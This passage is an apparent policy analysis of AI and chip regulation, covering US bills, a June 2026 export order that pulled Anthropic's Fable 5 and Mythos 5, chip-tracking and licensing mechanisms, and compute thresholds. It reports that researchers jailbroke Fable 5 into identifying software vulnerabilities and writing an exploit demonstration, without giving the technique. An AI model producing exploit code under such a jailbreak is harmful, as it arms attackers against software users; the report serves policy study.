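Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies in August but did not publish it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, and leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a reported provision that would limit employees' access to their own company's model while the government reviews it. The provision matters for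 self-binding because companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. But companies can decline to submit their models, and outsiders can't check unpublished terms. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments apply only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding federal standards.

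Several proposals in Congress would create such standards. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and provide for independent organisations to verify developers' claims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would also restrict state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925.

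Two other proposals would let officials stop a model. A bipartisan bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The other proposal, which senators were negotiating in September 2026, would impose a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). It would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

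Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording.

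Even if Congress passed Anthropic's bill, it would restrict American developers far less than export licensing restricts Chinese companies. A Chinese company must persuade BIS to approve a chip purchase and goes without the chips in the meantime, whereas an American developer could proceed under the bill unless the government persuaded a judge to intervene. The Homeland Security bill and the Senate proposal are closer to export licensing because officials could act on their own judgement. All three were still proposals in December 2026.

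### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The federal government has once forced an American developer to withdraw a leading model, using an export control. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

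On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before the company transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export".

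Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the agency to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. Lutnick wrote that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

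According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and since 2009 it had advised industry that using software remotely was not an export. The firm accepts that the concern about military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

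Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern, that the jailbreak was narrow, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an administration official blamed the company, saying it had responded recklessly to problems with the release.

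Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, whether other developers would receive similar orders, and whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

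Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, which the Washington Examiner obtained and reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

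By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government early access to important new models, rapid warning of serious jailbreaks, resources for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also reported that, in its own tests, at least eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives had also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

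OpenAI received a government request rather than an order. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said in its launch announcement that officials had asked for the limited preview and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI scheduled the wider release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

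### Self-restraint or denial by nationality?

As written, the June order denied access by nationality. Americans needed no licence, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving them if it had been able to identify them. It would then have lost its foreign customers and the work of some of its staff, but an American criminal could still have used the same jailbreak on the same model. If the government had feared misuse by people of any nationality, it would have wanted the flaw fixed before anybody used the model again.

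The way the order ended suggests a concern broader than nationality. Commerce lifted it after Anthropic improved its safeguards, which apply to users of every nationality, and did not ask for a nationality check. The partial exemption of 26 June also depended on whether officials trusted an organisation, since it covered that organisation's foreign employees too.

Dominance explains the order poorly, because the order took a leading American product off the world market. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and promoted it as free of borders. The order also interfered with an American laboratory's work. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate this effect when they argue that the ban locked most American laboratories' own engineers out of their best models because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. Many foreign-born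 engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. After the order ended, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but he would probably have said this whatever the order's aim.

Rival-specific security fits best, because it explains both the stated fear of foreign military intelligence and the exclusion of foreigners. The restraint on Americans was a side effect, but it still deserves some weight. The Appellate Body counted effects that anyone could predict from a measure's text, and Commerce could have predicted that a company with hundreds of millions of users could not sort them by nationality in an evening.

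The order applied to only one company, which is a stronger reason not to call it self-binding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicate, a general safety rule would have covered them too. The episode proves that the government can stop an American developer, but not that all American developers are under the same duty.

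The delay to GPT-5.6 had less legal force but came closer to self-restraint, because American customers had to wait along with foreign ones. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a developer, and Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". Conner (2026) goes further in *The Many Open Questions*, describing a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. But the reported reason for the delay again partly concerned rivals, since intelligence agencies wanted to find threats before criminals and hostile governments got access. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the next developer will face the same treatment.

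### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes the same duties on European and foreign developers. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess the risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. Mistral, a French company, has the same obligations as OpenAI if its model falls into that category. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Because the record is so short, the existence of that power is better evidence of whether the rules bind European developers than the number of times the Commission has used it.

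Europe has few frontier developers, however, so most of the AI Act's burden falls on American firms, much as Japan's liquor tax fell mostly on foreign producers without naming them. The Act is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than the same law would be in the United States, where it would slow the leading domestic firms. The comparison doesn't show that the Act is protectionist, because a European developer that builds a dangerous model gets no lighter treatment.

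China's regime binds its own developers most directly. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public must first pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can fine or suspend it. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 large models had completed this filing by the end of 2025. That number shows how widely the rule applies, but because it counts approvals, it is weak evidence of how strict the regulator is. The rule has delayed developers. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until regulators approved it at the end of August.

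Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that Americans are wrong to think China is racing ahead unregulated, and the filings support that conclusion. China's rules do less well on the second step of the test, which requires a duty aimed at the same danger. Much of the review concerns what a chatbot might say, including about politics. It applies when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without review.

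The test can mislead, as another of their examples shows. After Washington approved limited exports of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them, even though they were better than the available domestic chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI, but they also say that Beijing wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chipmakers. A state can restrain its own developers for industrial or political reasons, so an analyst who skipped the second step would mistake this restraint for a safety measure.

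### What export law cannot do

The main objection to the first test is that BIS has no power to impose general limits on domestic developers. The Export Control Reform Act gives the agency authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, but not over how many chips a Californian company buys for a data centre in Texas. A BIS rule would therefore omit such limits whether its drafters cared about safety, security or dominance, so their absence is not evidence of the rule's purpose.

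The objection holds for a single BIS rule, which should be graded "not applicable". Just Security makes the related point that, in the case of the Anthropic order, Commerce may have no option but private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety regulation. An official who was sincerely worried about Fable 5 might have used export law because it was the only tool available, and export law treats foreigners differently from Americans.

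But the state can impose rules that the agency cannot. Congress wrote the export law and could write a domestic one. The president can propose legislation, but the June executive order stated that its review would not become a licensing requirement. The government has not always treated its export powers as fixed, either. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce acted as if it had authority over remote access while a bill to give BIS that authority was still before Congress. A fair test therefore compares everything a state demands of foreigners with everything it demands of its own developers, whichever agency or legislature is responsible.

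The United States partly meets the first test. Some American developers must by law publish safety plans and report incidents, and federal officials have delayed two companies' models. But no American developer needs permission to acquire compute or train a model. The federal review before release is officially voluntary, and the government hasn't published the terms.

Judging all the laws together makes the result less precise, partly because different bodies made them. California's legislature passed SB 53, so that law is no evidence of BIS's motives. Crediting the Trump administration with SB 53 would also be odd, since Bullock writes that the administration had earlier engaged with AI risk mainly by trying to override state safety laws. An analyst should therefore report state and federal duties separately and credit the federal government only for its own.

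A government motivated by safety may also lack a domestic law for many reasons. Companies may lobby against it, or senators may fail to agree. Officials may trust domestic firms more than foreign ones, or believe that restraint would forfeit a lead that protects everyone. In the invented example used earlier, 80 percent of safety-motivated controls and 10 percent of dominance-motivated ones bind the state's own developers. If political deadlock blocks half of all such domestic rules, whatever the government's aim, the figures fall to 40 and 5 percent. Finding a binding domestic rule still favours safety by 8 to 1, but finding none now favours dominance by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1, instead of 4.5 to 1.

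America's weak domestic rules are therefore only modest evidence against a safety motive. A binding federal law that delayed American developers when their models were dangerous would be much stronger evidence of a safety motive, but only for the controls the government kept or adopted alongside it.

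## Second test: who holds the power to enforce

A rule could bind every developer in the world and still serve dominance if a single government decided who had broken it. That government could overlook breaches by its own companies, or delay a rival's licence until the rival gave way in some other dispute. Enforcing a control involves five powers, which different bodies can hold:

- **Writing the rule:** deciding which chips and customers it covers, and changing it later.
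- **Licensing:** deciding individual applications.
- **Inspecting:** finding out where chips are and what their owners do with them.
- **Punishing:** fining violators, cutting off their supplies or disabling their chips.
- **Hearing appeals:** reviewing any of these decisions when someone objects.

For each power, the analyst asks whether it lies with one ministry, several agencies of one government, an alliance, an international body or the chip itself. A single control can divide its powers among several of these. Under the NPT, for example, international inspectors look for violations, but punishment depends largely on the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

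Sharing the power to enforce chip controls is evidence of a safety motive only if the other holders can refuse to go along. Agencies that answer to the same president can correct each other's mistakes, but they can't stop a policy the president wants. Allies can, although they may also want to keep the restricted country behind.

### The five powers in American law

BIS has unusual freedom in writing the chip rules. Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and consider comments before it takes effect, and people the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from both the comment requirement and this kind of court challenge. BIS often invites comments anyway, but it can put a rule into force before considering them, as it did in October 2022. Companies can still sue on narrower grounds, such as that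 BIS violated the Constitution.

BIS can also act by letter. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the government said it would grant the licences, though no published threshold had changed since April.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications alongside Commerce, and disagreements can go to the president. Applicants have no right to a licence. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for a bill on chip smuggling, notes that approval is not presumed. The office therefore did not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business.

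BIS officers inspect buyers' premises abroad, but only where the host government lets them in, so importing states already have some control over inspection. BIS also investigates and fines violators. In 2023 it fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS.

### The foreign direct product rule

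To apply the foreign direct product rule, BIS in outline asks two questions about a product made abroad:

1. Did the maker use listed American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from it?
2. Is the product of a listed type, or going to a listed destination or customer?

If the answer to both is yes, the seller needs an American licence. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the first condition rarely excludes anything, and BIS can widen or narrow the rule by changing the second. In 2020 it used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips in Taiwan that Huawei, a Chinese customer, had designed. Taiwan's government had no vote on the rule, and neither company could appeal to a body outside the United States.

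Allies have more say over chipmaking machines, because the Netherlands and Japan license their own exports. Both introduced controls on advanced equipment in 2023, after American pressure. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two older ASML models that the United States had been controlling directly. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment that December, it exempted shipments from several countries, including both allies.

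That independence would narrow under a bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that partner governments would get 150 days to align their controls with America's. Companies such as ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Under these terms, an ally could set stricter controls than Washington's but not more lenient ones.

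The American chip controls therefore do not meet the second test, because one government holds every power except access for inspectors. The equipment controls, which allies help run, partly meet it, as CoCom did.

### Congressional review

Congress may soon take some of the licensing power. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026. According to Faisal, the act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

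Congress has a similar power over major arms sales and has never stopped one by passing a resolution of disapproval, largely because the president can veto it. The review would still force the administration to defend its approvals in public. But it would only let Congress block sales that BIS had approved, and wouldn't help a foreign buyer that BIS had unfairly refused. It is a safeguard against lax licensing, which a government could want whether it was concerned with safety, security or dominance.

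### Who would hold the keys to a chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could do some of the inspecting and punishing. A chip could report its location or stop working without a visit from an officer. But someone has to set the conditions and hold the cryptographic keys used to enforce them.

These keys come in pairs. The holder of a private key uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't forge them. Whoever holds the private keys therefore has much of the power to enforce.

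**Location checks** are the simplest mechanism. TechSpot describes the basic method, in which a remote server estimates a chip's position from the time its signals take to travel. With keys added, a check could run as follows:

1. The chipmaker puts a unique private key in each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it.
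4. The server verifies the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and measures the delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, that time covers a round trip, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the chip's key and uses it elsewhere. TechSpot cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, as saying the method would locate chips at the country level.

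The server's operator learns where the chip is but can't disable it with this check alone. The chipmaker usually holds another private key, which it uses to sign updates to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Whoever controls that key could add functions the buyer never agreed to, so a government that accepts location checks also has to trust the chipmaker and anyone who can give the chipmaker orders.

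**Expiring operating licences** give the key holder more power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by a researcher named Petrie that would embed up to 10,000 small security blocks in each chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. A licence might work like this:

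1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer uses its private key to sign a licence that contains the number and an allowance of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer stored in its permanent memory.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip stops until the owner gets another licence.

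The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The issuer can stop the chip by declining to sign a new licence, even if the chip is offline. Nobody has yet built a working version of this metering. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

With **remote disabling**, a chip runs until it receives a signed command to stop. The chipmaker, a government or both hold the private key that signs the command. An owner can block the command by disconnecting the chip, so remote disabling works best against chips that have to stay online. If the issuer goes bankrupt or loses its key, the chips keep working, which makes remote disabling less threatening than an expiring licence. Theft of the key is a greater threat than it would be with an expiring licence, because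 the thief could shut down many chips at once.

Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, originally planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he now intends to propose licences for operating advanced chips in 2027.

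### The H20 dispute

Countries that import the chips object that such mechanisms give a foreign government power over their data centres. Location records could reveal where sensitive computing happens, and an issuer could refuse to renew licences during a trade dispute. A chipmaker's assurances do not remove these risks, because its government can overrule the company. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

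China raised this objection on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for sale again. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the chip, meaning hidden ways to control it or get information from it remotely. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It asked Nvidia for documents but published no technical evidence of a back door.

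Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should not have kill switches either, because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit them. He compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that let officials decrypt conversations and turned out to have security flaws.

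China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The specific accusation is weak without published evidence. But the broader worry is reasonable, because American lawmakers were openly proposing to require such features, and a firmware update can change a chip after its buyer has inspected it.

American companies have made a related argument about lost sales. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* outlines the concern that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to other suppliers, which would defeat the administration's goal of making the world rely on American AI infrastructure. A government that wanted only dominance might therefore reject tracking, so support for tracking isn't in itself evidence of a dominance motive. Who controls the keys and the information is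 better evidence of motive.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American bill closest to putting hardware-enabled mechanisms into law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors, including Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June.

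That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require Commerce to:

- study possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days;
- propose regulations within 270 days; and
- within a year, make exporters secure advanced data-centre chips with a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them.

Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

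- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks with a "trusted landmark server"; or
- another method that Commerce considers reliable.

The second option favours American cloud companies. They could vouch for their own chips abroad if they certified that they kept continuous control of them, while a foreign company would first have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable. The text does not specify who would run the server for location checks or who would have to trust it.

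The act covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, and states that it does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. Catching smugglers doesn't require tracking chips that are still in the United States, but a register meant to find dangerous training runs anywhere would have to include them.

The text uses the same wording for kill switches and for geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The act doesn't direct Commerce to require either. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable chips without due process. The June text protects a foreign buyer less, because it doesn't forbid Commerce to require a kill switch and leaves the department's other powers intact.

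Commerce would also get discretion over the act's enforcement. It could:

- keep a record of each exported chip's location and user;
- add countries to the list of destinations of concern; and
- waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness, if it also found them inconsistent with national security and its other powers insufficient to deal with foreign competition.

Congress would receive 30 days' notice of a waiver. Commerce would have to consult the public, but the act also extends section 1762 to the new rules, so companies could not use the ordinary procedural law to challenge a poor consultation in court. As drafted, the act does not meet the second test. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need about ten more employees to carry out the act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

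Successive drafts gave Commerce more freedom. The August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification", but in 2026 such a mechanism became one option among several. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, finds that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits, unlike random inspections, would give a buyer time to hide evidence. The March 2026 version Rehman quotes required companies to report chips that failed verification, but by June the text said only that the final rule "may" include such a duty.

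The chip industry opposed the bill as impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

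Foster cosponsors the bill, so his account of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require many foreign cloud customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Commerce could also choose audits, which require no new technology, so the act would not be infeasible even if the industry is right that nobody has tested location checks on a global scale.

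The bill's prospects have improved. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed stronger chip restrictions for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act to the defence bill. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and none of the three was law.

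Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign the chip-sale measures as part of the defence bill because he wants the military spending in it (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

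### Can only one state act fast enough?

Defenders of unilateral enforcement argue, with good examples, that shared enforcement is too slow for AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, decides by consensus among 42 members, including Russia. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan's controls took effect only the following July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023.

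The argument applies much more to some of the five powers than to others. A government may need to rewrite a threshold or stop a shipment within days. Audits and appeals come afterwards, so sharing power over them causes little delay. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took effect almost immediately but lasted long enough for someone outside Commerce to examine the evidence.

American export law already has a model for acting quickly under a time limit. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from receiving American exports, without hearing the company first, but the order lapses after 180 days unless BIS renews it. An international version could let one state halt a shipment immediately but require other states' agreement to extend the halt. Agreement would still be hard to reach if the suspected violator had a vote, so the arrangement would need to exclude that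 state from the vote or decide by majority.

The need for speed can therefore explain why a safety-minded government would act alone at first, but not why it would keep every power indefinitely.

### Interim or permanent control

An expiry date, outside audits and an offer to transfer authority would distinguish temporary unilateral enforcement from permanent control over other countries' computing.

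A sunset is a date on which a control ends unless someone renews it, so its value depends on who can renew it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force by extending emergency powers every year until Congress passed the 2018 act. That act has no general expiry date, and neither does the June text of the Chip Security Act. The 18 months in the AI OVERWATCH Act are a minimum for the ban on Blackwell-class chips, so they don't guarantee that the ban will end. A sunset would be better evidence of interim control if renewal required another government's consent.

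An outside audit would let people who don't answer to the controlling state check how it uses its powers. They could compare licence decisions with the published criteria, or confirm that the operators of location servers collect only location data. The Chip Security Act requires reports to the US Congress. Congress is independent of Commerce, but reporting to it gives an importing state little reassurance. Rehman suggests that records of chips' locations and users could help verify a future treaty, and criticises the bill for making those records optional. A government that planned to join such a treaty would have good reason to keep them from the start.

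An offer to transfer authority is most convincing when it names the recipient and the conditions. The United States made such a transfer when the Commerce Department gave up its oversight of changes to the internet's root zone, the master directory of top-level domains such as .org. The department announced its conditions in 2014 and handed over the role in 2016 to ICANN, a non-profit organisation with participants from around the world. The stakes were much lower than they would be with AI chips, but the safeguards for the root zone's cryptographic key are a useful example of shared control. ICANN keeps the key in secure facilities in the United States, and staff can use it only if at least three of a group of volunteers from different countries take part.

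For operating licences, the manufacturer has to prepare for a transfer before it sells the chip. Petrie's design stores the public key in permanent memory, so a new authority could issue licences only with the old authority's private key, and nobody could prove that the old authority had not kept a copy. A government that meant to share control could require chips to hold several authorities' public keys and accept only licences signed by at least two of those authorities. This idea is related to researchers' proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. If the chips accepted only the government's own signature, it would keep control of them until their owners replaced them, even if it had promised to share control.

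## Third test: whether the triggers track catastrophic risk

A trigger is the fact that makes a control apply, such as the speed of a chip or the location of a customer's head office. The third test is whether that fact has much to do with the chance of mass harm. A government could restrain its own developers and share enforcement with its allies but still aim its rules at something other than danger.

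To run the test, an analyst first writes down the rule's trigger, which is what an official has to measure before the rule applies. The analyst then needs an account of how AI could cause mass harm, such as a very capable system escaping its developers' control or terrorists using a model to design a pathogen. Finally, the analyst imagines two customers who differ only in that measurement. If the account gives no reason to think one is more dangerous than the other, the trigger doesn't follow from it.

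### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What officials measure | Link to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Speed or memory bandwidth of one chip | Indirect: many slow chips can replace a few fast ones |
| Quantity of compute | Size of a cluster, or operations used in training | Fairly close: more compute usually produces more capable models |
| Model capability | Results of tests, such as simulated cyberattacks | Direct, but known only after training |
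| End use | What the customer does with the chips | Direct if the use is dangerous, but easy to hide |
| Nationality | Where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters | None without a further premise |

A single chip's performance matters only because it affects how much computing power a customer can put together. A customer who can't get the fastest chips can buy more of the slower ones and spend more on electricity and networking. A limit on chip speed therefore makes a dangerous training run more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

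A trigger based on end use is well suited to preventing misuse, and BIS relies on one when it exempts recommender systems from the November 2026 rule. But a cluster used to recommend films one day can be used to train a cyberattack model the next, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on inspections.

A trigger based on nationality needs more explanation. If a government believes that one country's developers are careless, or that it cannot inspect them, then carelessness or refusing inspections would be a better trigger, because a company could avoid it by behaving differently. The United States drew up Country Group D:5 for arms embargoes, so the list includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, whose companies are far from building advanced AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports a different argument, that the United States can slow its own frontier development only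 if China slows down too.

Malaysia is among five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that an exporter now needs a licence to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre there, but can supply an American-owned one without a licence, subject to a monthly reporting requirement. The two data centres could be used to train equally dangerous models. The distinction makes more sense as a way to prevent smuggling, since American courts can punish the American company.

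A trigger can also depend on where chips are. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says that BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese developer therefore needed a licence to install advanced chips in Shanghai but could rent the same chips in Malaysia and train the same model. The November rule narrows that gap, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A regulator worried about the model itself would want a check there too, although American officials can at least inspect data centres in their own country.

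### Twelve million TPP

The November rule applies above 12 million TPP of computing power. To compare that with thresholds in other laws, an analyst has to convert it into FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is the standard measure of a model's training compute. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Twelve million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s.
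2. At full speed, 760 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
3. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they reach 40 percent of full speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
4. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of that length uses about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4 times as much. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold for dangerous models at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 43 times as much. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶.

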